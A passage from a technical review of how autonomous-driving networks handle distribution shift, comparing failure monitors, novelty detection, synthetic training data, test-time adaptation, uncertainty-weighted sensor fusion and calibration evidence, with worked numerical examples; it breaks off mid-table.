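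Rahman and colleagues emphasise that the monitor trained on BDD100K still caught 81% of the failures on KITTI, a higher share than on BDD100K itself. They do not give its false alarm rate, but with an AUROC of 0.587, it probably flagged more than 60% of the good frames too.

Test data can be unfamiliar even without a move to a new country. Xiong and colleagues plotted UniAD's planning vectors and found that training and test sequences from the same dataset formed partly separate clusters. One group of test frames fell into a gap between the training examples, and the monitor raised false alarms there. Blending pairs of training examples, a common way of making a network more robust, did not help.

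RiskMonitor also depends on what the planner has detected. At a threshold that flagged 10% of safe frames, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of UniAD's collisions with objects UniAD had detected, but only 18% of those with objects it had missed. With VAD the figures were 70% and 75%, so not every planner has this weakness. In 1,369 of 6,019 test frames, UniAD tracked no vehicle and the monitor could not produce a score. In the simulator, the monitor never raised an alarm when this happened. If fog hid every vehicle from UniAD, RiskMonitor would raise no alarm.

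Supporters reply that a car can combine failure prediction with a novelty score. Advani and colleagues describe a 2023 trajectory-forecasting monitor by Julian Wiederer and others that does this by attaching a density model and an error predictor to the same frozen encoder. The density model was better than the error predictor at detecting new kinds of scene but worse at predicting errors. REDOUBT, a 2025 system for checking planned motion, pairs a test for distribution shift with the uncertainty of the planner's output.

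The simplest way to combine an error predictor with a novelty score is to raise an alarm when either crosses its threshold. The error predictor then covers ordinary scenes, and the novelty score covers scenes for which the error predictor has no relevant training. If each raises false alarms on 5% of good frames, independently of the other, the pair raises them on 9.75%. The car would also again raise alarms in scenes that are merely unusual, which failure prediction was meant to prevent. The novelty score should have its own encoder, so that the two scores do not miss the same changes.

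## The view that wider training and better sensing matter more than detection

A detector can warn that fog may have made a network's predictions unreliable, but it doesn't help a driverless car drive through the fog. The car can slow down or stop, but a stopped car on a motorway is also a hazard, and its passengers still need to reach their destination. Some engineers conclude that their effort is better spent on training the network with foggy scenes, or on sensors that fog barely affects.

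Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) showed in *Centaur* that a cautious response to uncertainty can lower a planner's overall score. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the Hydra-MDP planner scored 90.3 out of 100 and human drivers scored 94.8. They then added a fallback: whenever the planner's uncertainty crossed a threshold, the car switched to the nearest of 20 stored paths that score well in most scenes. Collisions became rarer, but the overall score fell to between 63 and 66 because the progress score dropped from 86.5 to below 15.

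However, this test puts alarms at a disadvantage. In the paper's detection results, the best uncertainty measure flagged about 30% of frames. Replacing 30% of the paths could not have reduced progress that much, so the fallback must have taken over far more often.

The remedies change different distributions. Collecting or generating foggy images changes p, the training distribution, to cover more of the conditions the car encounters. A better sensor changes q, the distribution on the road, because a lidar scan of a dark street looks much like a scan of the same street at noon. If a camera image contains no trace of a pedestrian, more training data will not help, and the car needs another sensor.

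### Making the shifted condition familiar

The most direct way to change p is to record the missing scenes. In the earlier foggy-coast example, each foggy test image had a weight of 40, because fog made up 40% of the images on the road and only 1% of the data. If engineers collect fog images until they make up 20% of the data, the weight drops to 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. The network then has far more foggy images to learn from, and the estimate of its error is no longer based on only 30 mistakes.

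According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an AI model called the Critic searches the robotaxi fleet's recordings for bad driving, and riders also report problems. Other software labels the relevant scenes, and Waymo retrains its models on them and tests the result in simulation. Tesla can collect data from many more cars because it puts cameras in every one it sells. If it sells 500,000 cars, all of them collect data, the computer scientist Kilian Weinberger points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

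Wider training still requires finding the rare scenes among millions of ordinary miles, and a novelty or uncertainty score is a natural tool for that. The score doesn't have to be fast or precise, because it runs after the drive and a false alarm wastes only some computing or an engineer's time. Labelling is the other bottleneck. An interviewee in Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions* does not want to spend two years labelling winter recordings and hopes to train directly on unlabelled ones.

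Engineers can also add artificial fog to a clear image and keep the labels, because every car is still in the same place. If the fog hides a car completely, however, the label trains the network to guess. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a 2025 paper on synthetic fog, rain, snow and night, reports a relative gain of 1.85% in segmentation quality on ACDC's real bad-weather scenes without training on any real bad-weather images. That gain would raise a score of 75 to about 76.4. In *Drive&Gen* (2025), adding generated video to a planner's real training data cut its average path error over five seconds from 0.7548 to 0.7333, or about 3%, and the planner also improved significantly in rain. *FrozenDrive* (2026) converted ordinary scenes into night ones and reports better detection, mapping and planning on real night recordings.

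Wider training helps, but the measured gains are small compared with the losses. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost 50 to 63% of their score at night. Some of the gains may have come from extra training time. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) found that the benefit of earlier synthetic data became negligible once the baseline trained for twice as many passes through the data. The paper's own method, which edits 3D objects into driving videos, still helped with fewer than 2% synthetic samples.

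How much a network can learn from synthetic images depends on how realistic they are. *RealWeather* (2026) can render dense snowfall over a road full of puddles, but without an extra training stage, glare in real photographs caused it to draw unnatural precipitation. Training on Keser and colleagues' artificial rain, which puts drops on the lens, would not make a network more familiar with wet asphalt.

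In domain randomization, engineers randomly vary a simulator's lighting, textures and camera settings, often beyond what is realistic, rather than imitating any particular weather. They hope the resulting range will include real fog. This widens the training distribution p without requiring anyone to know the deployment distribution q in advance, but the network also has to learn many scenes that never occur.

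Domain adaptation uses unlabelled images from the new condition. In one common version, a second network is trained to classify images as clear or foggy from their features, while the driving network learns features that make this impossible. The features then have the same distribution in both conditions, although the image distributions p and q still differ. Matching the features causes errors if the label frequencies differ. Suppose 30% of clear images contain a pedestrian but only 5% of foggy ones do, because people stay at home. If the features match exactly, the network predicts a pedestrian equally often in both conditions, so a network that is always right in clear air is wrong on at least 25% of the foggy images. This adaptation also removes the difference that a feature-based monitor would need to detect fog.

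### Updating the network during the drive

A car can also adjust its network's weights while it drives, using the images it has just recorded. These images have no labels, so a popular method called Tent minimises the entropy of the network's predictions. This assumes that more confident predictions are more often right.

With two classes, let z be the gap between the raw scores and s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the resulting probability of the leading class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z · s(1 − s), so a step of size η changes the gap to

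z + η · z · s(1 − s).

The updates widen the gap in favor of whichever answer the network already prefers. Suppose there is a cyclist in the fog and the network gives "empty road" a probability of 0.60. With η = 5, applied directly to the gap, three updates raise that probability to 0.71, 0.86 and 0.95. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats, but the answer is still wrong. An uncertainty monitor would have been more likely to catch the error before the updates.

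In a real network, all images share the same weights, so updates that suit most images can lower its confidence on the others. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) found that confidence mostly fell on images the network got wrong. The change in confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.58 for the adapted network's confidence alone, which is hardly better than guessing.

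If the updates continue, the network can collapse. In a test with heavy simulated snow, *COME* (2024) found that accuracy rose briefly, then fell quickly until the model was useless. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes a shortcut in which the network minimizes entropy by becoming almost certain about every input. The objective doesn't require those answers to be correct. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, traces the failure to the shift itself, which can merge the clusters of different classes before the first update. The updates then reinforce the wrong grouping.

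As one remedy, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) updates the model only on images whose predictions already have low entropy. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) also restores the original weights when the average entropy becomes too small, using very low uncertainty as a warning sign.

Sima and colleagues had more success with a restrained version for planning. Their method sorts 100 candidate paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, adds up the planner's scores in each, and minimises the entropy of the five totals. It takes one small gradient step, averages the gradient over four earlier frames, and updates only the part of the planner that scores paths. The NAVSIM score rose from 90.3 to 92.6, closing about half the gap to human drivers. On 39 bad-weather scenes, it rose from 35.7 to 60.2, compared with 90.7 for humans.

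On 11 scenes where the car had to yield, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. The sample is small, but a lower score is especially concerning when the car has to yield. In another scene, the update failed to correct a confident mistake. All the tests used recorded drives, so the planner's choices never affected what happened next. AdaRIP avoids reinforcing mistakes by asking an expert for the right path, but a driverless car has no expert on board.

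### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, and most other robotaxi operators also combine different types of sensors.

One argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car, which brings in more data, and using only one kind of sensor avoids conflicts between different kinds. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says cameras also work well in the dark if the network receives the raw "photon count". Ordinary image processing reduces each pixel to 8 bits, or 256 levels of brightness. *Tesla FSD Perception*, a set of personal notes on the system, quotes a Tesla release note about switching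 one network to 10-bit data, which has 1,024 levels.

Raw data can preserve faint differences, but the amount of light the sensor collects still limits which differences can be detected. Suppose each pixel of dark asphalt collects 100 photons on average and each pixel of a grey kitten collects 110. Photon counts fluctuate by about the square root of their average, here 10, so a single pixel is not enough to tell the two apart. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the fluctuation to 1, and the kitten stands out clearly. A kitten further away may cover only four pixels, which leaves a fluctuation of 5, half the difference between the kitten and the asphalt.

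Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Tesla extended its Austin service from 10 to 11 p.m. in October 2026, and that Musk named grey kittens on grey tarmac as the main problem still to solve. Musk may be right about what the software could achieve, but Tesla is limiting the service's hours for now.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, concedes that cameras can roughly match a human driver, but argues that "weak sensing" makes progress level off too early for a car that must be much safer than a human. Cameras depend on outside light and lose detail in darkness and glare. Lidar sends out its own light, so night and low sun hardly affect it, and radar works through fog, rain and snow. Dolgov showed an example from a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was almost blank while lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside.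 Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot fully make up for a sensor that never recorded the object. Axios also notes that the safety standards Waymo wants would favour the company.

Both companies cite their mileage. In Longport's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy cited 380,000 unsupervised miles without a major accident as proof that cameras suffice. This is weak evidence, because even if major accidents happened once every 127,000 miles on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 380,000. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had. That is much stronger evidence that its cars are safe, but it does not show how much the sensors contribute, since Waymo also uses detailed maps and a separate system that checks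 every planned path.

A second sensor is most useful when it fails in different conditions from the first. Suppose a camera network misses 30% of pedestrians at night and a lidar network misses 5%. If these misses are independent, both networks miss the same pedestrian in only 1.5% of cases. A second camera would add much less, because darkness impairs both cameras. The benefit also depends on how the software combines the signals. On the bad-weather scenes of Sima and colleagues, a planner with cameras and lidar scored 55.2, while its camera-only counterpart scored 62.8.

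### Weighting each sensor by its uncertainty

Suppose the camera network estimates the distance to a car as 24 metres with a variance of 16, and the lidar network estimates 20 metres with a variance of 1. A plain average gives 22 metres with a variance of 4.25, which is worse than lidar alone. Dividing each estimate by its variance before averaging gives

(24/16 + 20/1) / (1/16 + 1/1) = 20.2 metres,

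with a variance of 0.94, slightly better than lidar alone. This works only if the variances are right. If fog misleads the camera network into a variance of 0.25, the result is 23.2 metres, and the worse sensor dominates.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, apply the idea to small regions of each sensor's data, so that mud on one part of the lens does not discredit the whole image. They train the variance on artificial damage. Software adds one of eight camera faults, such as glare, mud or low light, or one of five lidar faults, and records the damage M to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network learns the target

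log V = log V_clean + αM.

For most outputs α is 3, so the variance should be about 20 times (e³) the clean value where the signal is destroyed, and 4.5 times where M is 0.5. The software then multiplies each region's features by exp(−ηV), where V is the variance and η is a learned constant. With η = 0.1, features keep 90% of their strength where the variance is 1 and 14% where it is 20. Each sensor also gets an overall weight, which depends on its more reliable regions and never falls below 0.15.

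Tao and colleagues tested this on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, with a fault present for the whole of each route. TransFuser, the main competitor, also combines camera and lidar features but has no measure of damage. These are the driving scores:

| Damaged sensor | Damaged sensor alone | Equal weights | TransFuser | Variance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
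| Lidar | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | not tested | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

Weighting both sensors equally did slightly worse than using the damaged sensor alone, even though it added data from the intact one. The variance-guided version beat TransFuser by 8.5 to 13.7 points, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points over three runs. The comparison doesn't include a car driving with only the intact sensor, which would show how much the car gains by keeping the damaged one.

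The faults in the test were of the same kinds as those in training, although some were more severe, so the evidence covers only known kinds of fault. All of it comes from simulation. The variance rose at least threefold for 12 of the 13 faults but only 1.1-fold for a shift in colour, and Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate shift detector for such cases. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose with the severity of the damage because the lidar's variance increased more. *RAF* (2026) extends reliability weighting to radar.

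Uncertainty-weighted fusion still requires detection because, like an alarm, it needs an uncertainty estimate that stays accurate under shift. But it can respond by relying on another sensor while the car keeps driving.

### The conditions nobody has recorded

One objection to relying on wider training is that no fleet can record everything, and Waymo itself calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous scene, each of which occurs once in a billion miles. After 200 million miles, a fleet would have met about 18% of them. It would still meet one of the other 820 about once every 1.2 million miles, and Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. Simulation can fill some gaps, but only with scenes that a person chooses or a search program generates. Extra sensors don't solve this either, since an object can be clearly visible and still unlike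 anything in the training data. Weißenberg (2026) writes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither camera-only nor multi-sensor cars reliably recognise unusual scenarios.

The best reply is that the remaining risk may be small enough to accept. Many unfamiliar scenes cause no crash, and people also drive badly in conditions they have never met. If a car has 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, keeping it off the road until it can handle everything would lead to more deaths. An alarm that often stops the car for harmless scenes also has drawbacks.

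This argument is good for the places and weather in which Waymo measured its record, but weaker for new ones, because a scene that is rare in Phoenix can be common elsewhere. heise online's *New Waymo robotaxis Ojai better suited for bad weather* reports that Waymo plans to operate in Boston, one of the snowiest large American cities, and is improving its lidar, radar and software for rain and snow. Averages per mile also don't show that a storm reaches every car in a city at once. Kurrant's *Why Real-Time Environmental Data Infrastructure Is the Unsolved Problem* reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits across the fleet after an incident with standing water in San Antonio. Such limits work only if the car or its operator can tell when the weather exceeds them.

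## Does uncertainty rise when predictions get worse?

A car can use its network's uncertainty as a warning only if it rises when the predictions get worse. Supporters of predictive uncertainty think it does, while supporters of separate monitors think fog can spoil both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate. The evidence looks more contradictory than it is because researchers have tested three different claims. The first is that uncertainty rises on average under shift. The second is that uncertainty ranks errors, meaning that wrong predictions tend to have higher uncertainty than right ones. The third and strictest is calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the network is wrong.

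Suppose a network makes 300 predictions in clear air and 300 in fog, and attaches one of three error probabilities to each (the numbers are invented):

| Stated chance of error | Predictions in each condition | Errors in clear air | Errors in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Average uncertainty is 14% in both clear air and fog, although the error rate triples from 14% to 43%. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore rises from 0 in clear air to 0.29 in fog. Predictions with a higher stated chance of error are still wrong more often in fog. The AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones is 0.73, compared with 0.76 in clear air.

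A network's average uncertainty can also rise in fog without helping anyone find the worst predictions there. If the network gave every clear image an uncertainty of 10% and every foggy one 40%, the average would rise, but good and bad predictions in the fog would have the same uncertainty.

Ranking is enough to choose which tenth of a day's recordings an engineer should look at. A planner that multiplies the probability of a pedestrian by the harm of hitting one needs calibrated probabilities, and so does a fixed alarm threshold. With the threshold at a 20% chance of error, the car in the example would accept the middle group in fog, where 40% of the predictions are wrong.

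### Calibration as the images get worse

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of calibration under shift. They trained classifiers on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blur, each at five strengths. The labels stayed the same, so this is covariate shift. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the damage grew, for every method they tested.

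The table shows the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the 80 damaged versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
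| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On a quarter of the damaged CIFAR-10 sets, the single network's confidence was off by an average of at least 29 percentage points. The ensemble did much better, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the benefit comes from having several networks, not just more weights.

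Dropout before the last layer is attractive for a car because it needs little extra computation, but on CIFAR-10 it was no better than an ordinary network. Diet and colleagues say last-layer dropout was better calibrated under shift than full dropout, which is the reverse of the actual result.

Ensembles don't always improve calibration. Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the inputs in a dataset of clicks on online advertisements, and the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the single network. None of their tests used driving images.

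### Why recalibration fails, and a partial repair

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw class scores by a constant T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on normal validation images. Suppose a two-class network often produces raw scores that differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but it is right on only 88% of those images. Setting T = 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. If fog then lowers the accuracy on images with that gap to 60%, T would need to be about 10, but the car still uses 2. With two classes, temperature scaling also doesn't change how images rank by confidence, because dividing every gap by the same constant keeps them in the same order.

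Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, let T vary with how familiar each object looks. Their detector represents every candidate object as a vector of 256 numbers. A normalizing flow learns which vectors are common among correct detections in the training data, and the density of a new vector then adjusts the temperature:

T(z) = T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · d)).

The variable d is the number of standard deviations between the density of the vector z and its usual value, and s is a learned sensitivity. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the temperature must stay between (1 − γ)T and (1 + γ)T. With T = 2 and γ = 0.5, the maximum temperature is 3, which would lower the foggy confidence in the example from 0.88 to 0.79, still well above the true 0.60.

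The method also adjusts the variances of each box's position and size. Beemelmanns and colleagues report that it consistently beat ordinary recalibration on normal and shifted data, for both a camera-based and a lidar-based detector. The method can only work if unfamiliar objects are also the ones the detector gets wrong.

A training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) also improved results on the older kind of test, with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most competing methods at every level of corruption in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

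### Ranking errors with a single network

Single-pass methods would require less computation in a car than an ensemble, and many of them are good at detecting out-of-distribution images. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods can also tell wrong predictions from right ones. They call this property "calibration", but they measured it by AUROC, which reflects only how well the methods rank wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones. Most of the methods output a distance or a density instead of a probability, so their calibration in the usual sense can't be measured.

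They trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes and added artificial damage to its test images. For a more realistic shift, they trained on midday scenes from the CARLA simulator, then lowered the sun step by step until it was below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps. These are the AUROC values for separating wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones, over all strengths of shift together:

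| Source of uncertainty | Damaged Cityscapes | CARLA, changing light and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 |

The last three are single-pass methods. SNGP replaces the network's final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. MIR and DDU fit a Gaussian mixture to the network's features and use low density as a measure of uncertainty. In CARLA, DDU did worse than guessing, which means that wrongly labelled pixels tended to have more familiar features than correctly labelled ones. Postels and colleagues explain that features also contain information irrelevant to whether the label is right, and a change in that information still counts as uncertainty in a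 density score.

They write that SNGP consistently beats plain softmax entropy, but their table shows SNGP slightly behind it in CARLA. The ensemble beat softmax entropy there by only 0.009, and it fell behind on their other measure, which tracks accuracy as more uncertain pixels are included. On damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the gap was much larger, with an AUROC of 0.850 for the ensemble and 0.782 for softmax entropy. An ensemble's extra computation is therefore harder to justify in the driving simulator than on small photographs, at least if the goal is to rank pixels.

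In tests by Keser and colleagues, entropy was weak at separating foggy images from clear ones. It may still pick out the pixels within each image that are likely to be misclassified, because segmentation errors probably cluster along the edges of objects, where entropy is high in any weather.

### New cities and the error-retention curve

The difference between the claims is even clearer in real traffic. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 scenes that self-driving cars from the technology company Yandex had recorded in six places. For each scene, a network has to forecast five seconds of traffic from the previous five. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted scenes used during development come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. The final test set combines more dry Moscow scenes with shifted ones from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including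 some with rain or snow.

Malinin and colleagues adapted the ensemble method of Filos and colleagues to this task. An ensemble of five networks of the better-ranking type had an average forecasting error of 1.03 metres in dry Moscow and 1.30 metres under shift. Its uncertainty hardly changed, so the AUROC for detecting shifted scenes was close to 0.5.

They used an error-retention curve to test whether the more uncertain forecasts had larger errors. Suppose four forecasts are off by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5 metres, an average of 2. An expert replaces the most uncertain forecast with the true path, reducing its error to zero. The average falls to 0.75 metres if that forecast was off by 5 metres, but only to 1.875 if it was off by 0.5. The expert then replaces the rest, from most to least uncertain, and the curve plots the average error at each step. A smaller area under the curve means better ranking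 or smaller errors to begin with. If the ranking is random, the curve is on average a straight line down to zero, so the area is half the starting average error.

The uncertainty from the five networks ranked their errors fairly well, although it did not distinguish scenes in a new city from the rest. Their error over the whole test set was 1.08 metres, so random ranking would give an area of 0.54. The actual area was 0.26. A single network did almost as well, with an area of 0.29, compared with 0.58 for random ranking.

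Malinin and colleagues suggest that all the scenes may contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty, which would hide the effect of the shift. For example, a crowded junction in Moscow can be harder to forecast than an empty road in Tel Aviv. Judging by the averages, about four fifths of the test scenes also came from dry Moscow, so the curve mostly describes familiar traffic, and the ranking could be worse within the shifted scenes alone.

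The best measure of uncertainty also depends on whether it is used to detect shifted data or to find bad predictions. *Shifts* includes a temperature-forecasting task with new climates and seasons. On this task, disagreement among ten models detected shifted data with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for their total uncertainty, but total uncertainty was slightly better at finding bad forecasts.

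### When more accurate Bayesian averaging does worse

Ensembles and dropout only roughly approximate the Bayesian average over all plausible weights. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a closer approximation can be much less accurate under shift than an ordinary network. The study used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples weights from a close approximation of the true posterior. On normal CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer network averaged this way was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%.

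The cause is that some weights have no effect on the training images. Take an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network with one ReLU unit:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

Suppose the training data fix w₁ at 1, and x₂ is 0 in every training image, like a pixel in a black border. Then w₂x₂ is 0 for any w₂, so the data give no information about w₂. Bayes' rule therefore leaves w₂ with its prior distribution, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

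For the image (1, 0), every sample of the weights gives the correct output, 1. Suppose sensor noise changes the image to (1, 3), while the correct output is still 1. A sample with w₂ = −1 gives max(0, 1 − 3) = 0, one with w₂ = 0 gives 1, and one with w₂ = 1 gives 4. These three outputs average 1.67, and the average over the whole normal distribution is 1.76. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes w₂ to 0 and keeps the output at 1. Without the ReLU, the three samples would give −2, 1 and 4, which average 1, so the noise doesn't change a linear model's average prediction.

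The same problem arises when two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, even if neither is always black. The data then fix only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. That difference affects the predictions once noise makes the pixels differ. Izmailov and colleagues prove this for any linear relation that holds throughout the training inputs, and extend it to the small image patches that convolutional networks process. They found that noise was especially harmful, as their theory predicts, while shifting or rotating an image did less damage. On handwritten digits with artificial fog, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, but an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

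Ensembles avoid this problem because each network is trained in the ordinary way, and dropout avoids it because it is closely related to ordinary training. Arnez and colleagues argue that ensembles work because they approximate the Bayesian average, but a closer approximation gave worse predictions, which weakens this argument.

These experiments measured accuracy, though, and uncertainty can still rise when accuracy is poor. In the two-pixel example, the Bayesian samples range from 0 to 4 or more, so their disagreement would set off an alarm. Ten ordinary networks with w₂ = 0 would all output 1. That is fine if the second pixel is noise, but if the pixel shows something important, the ensemble gives no warning. Training without the penalty would leave w₂ at its random starting value in each network, so the networks would disagree.

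Izmailov and colleagues also propose fixing this with a prior that keeps weights small along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The prior improved accuracy under most kinds of image damage, but ordinary training still did better when the contrast changed. Even with this prior, exact averaging is not an option for cars, because sampling took hours on eight data-centre graphics cards even for small networks.

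### Uncertainty and failure in self-play

In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg found a strong link between uncertainty and failure in simulated traffic. They trained one small network to drive all 32 vehicles in a scene. Every vehicle earned a reward for driving well, and half earned an extra reward for raising the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, which filled the training with situations that were difficult for the network.

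The uncertainty measures how much five dropout runs of the network differ. It is the sum of the standard deviation of their estimates of how well the drive will go and their disagreement about the next action. After training, all the vehicles drove normally on 10,000 maps from Waymo's public dataset that were not used in training. This gave about 113,000 episodes, each following one vehicle. Marvi and colleagues sorted the episodes into ten equal groups by uncertainty and counted an episode as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose from each group to the next, from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

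They then used 1,000 training maps to fit a logistic curve that turns uncertainty into a probability of failure. On the 10,000 new maps, the ECE was 0.014, an average error of 1.4 percentage points. This is large relative to the average failure rate, which was at most 3.6%, the sum of the separate rates for collisions, leaving the road and not finishing. It is also larger than the failure rate in the lowest group. A low ECE is also easy to reach when nothing shifts. As Ovadia and colleagues point out, a model that gives every case the average rate is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which cases are more likely to fail.

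The ranking result is more impressive, because the most uncertain tenth of episodes accounted for at least 40% of the failures. It is unclear how useful this would be as a warning, because each episode has a single uncertainty value, which may partly reflect moments when the vehicle was already in trouble.

The study shows that dropout uncertainty can rank failures in new scenes of a familiar kind, and that a fitted curve carries over to such scenes. It doesn't show either under covariate shift, because the test maps, though new, came from the same dataset as the training maps. The network also receives the positions of vehicles and roads instead of camera images, so fog cannot affect its inputs. Marvi and colleagues also tested the network's driving on two other datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, and its success rate was 82% on Argoverse 2, compared with 99% on the Waymo maps. They don't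 report uncertainty results for those tests, although these would have been more informative here.

### Real bad weather and vision-language models

Recent tests in real weather give stronger evidence that uncertainty can rank images by error than that it is well calibrated. The dropout monitor of Vogt and colleagues ranked images by error about as well in rain, in snow and at night as in normal conditions. Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors and found that the YOLO models had the best-calibrated confidence, but the study measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which ignores missed objects.

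Diet and colleagues compared five-network ensembles with several kinds of dropout, using real snow from Canada as well as simulated rain and fog. Confidence estimates could get much worse under these shifts. Dropout worked best in the layers that extract features for rain, but in the last layers for fog and unusual objects. This makes it hard to decide where to put dropout, because engineers have to choose the layers before knowing what weather the car will meet. Carefully placed dropout could perform nearly as well as an ensemble while using fewer computing resources.

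A monitor trained to recognise damaged images can detect bad weather directly. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) trained one on artificial damage, and it recognised real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each category) of 84.2%. This is evidence that a car can detect the shift, but it doesn't show whether the driving network's own uncertainty rises with its errors.

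Some newer planners use vision-language models, which can answer text questions about camera images. Their uncertainty has an extra weakness, because the answer may depend mostly on the wording of the question. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) asked such models about driving in bad weather, then changed the weather in the image to fog, rain or snow. Moondream 2B, a small model, changed its answer for only 13.4% of the image pairs, and the larger InternVL3 8B for 27.9%. Some answers may have been right for both images, but the models also seemed to rely on typical associations, such as answering "yes" to headlights at night. A model whose answer barely changes in fog may also show little change in confidence.

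*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores uncertainty by combining the entropy of the answer with a measure of how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to it, so a confident answer that hardly depends on the image counts as uncertain. The paper also evaluates ranking with AUROC and calibration with ECE. More driving studies should evaluate the two separately.

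Planners can also fail abruptly. In an example from *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for planners built on such models, one planner scored 94 out of 100 on a sharp image and 86 at a blur radius of 5. At a radius of 6, its planned path left the drivable area. Another planner stayed above 91 throughout. The scene was chosen because it showed this contrast, so it does not indicate how common such failures are. To warn of the first planner's failure, an uncertainty signal would have to rise while the plans were still good, because only slightly more blur made the planner fail.

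## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong prediction?

Unlike uncertainty, which describes the network's prediction, a novelty score describes only the input. It can therefore help detect wrong predictions only if the network tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs. An input can be familiar or unfamiliar and the prediction can be right or wrong, which gives four possible cases. The table shows how each kind of monitor responds in each case if it works as intended.

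| Case | Example | Novelty monitor | Ensemble | Error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | A detector finds the car ahead on a sunny street | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Familiar, wrong | A forecaster expects a car to go straight, and it changes lane | No alarm | Alarm if the networks disagree | Alarm if its training included similar errors |
| Unfamiliar, right | A detector finds every car under an orange sky | False alarm | No alarm if no network uses the sky | No alarm if the sky doesn't affect its inputs |
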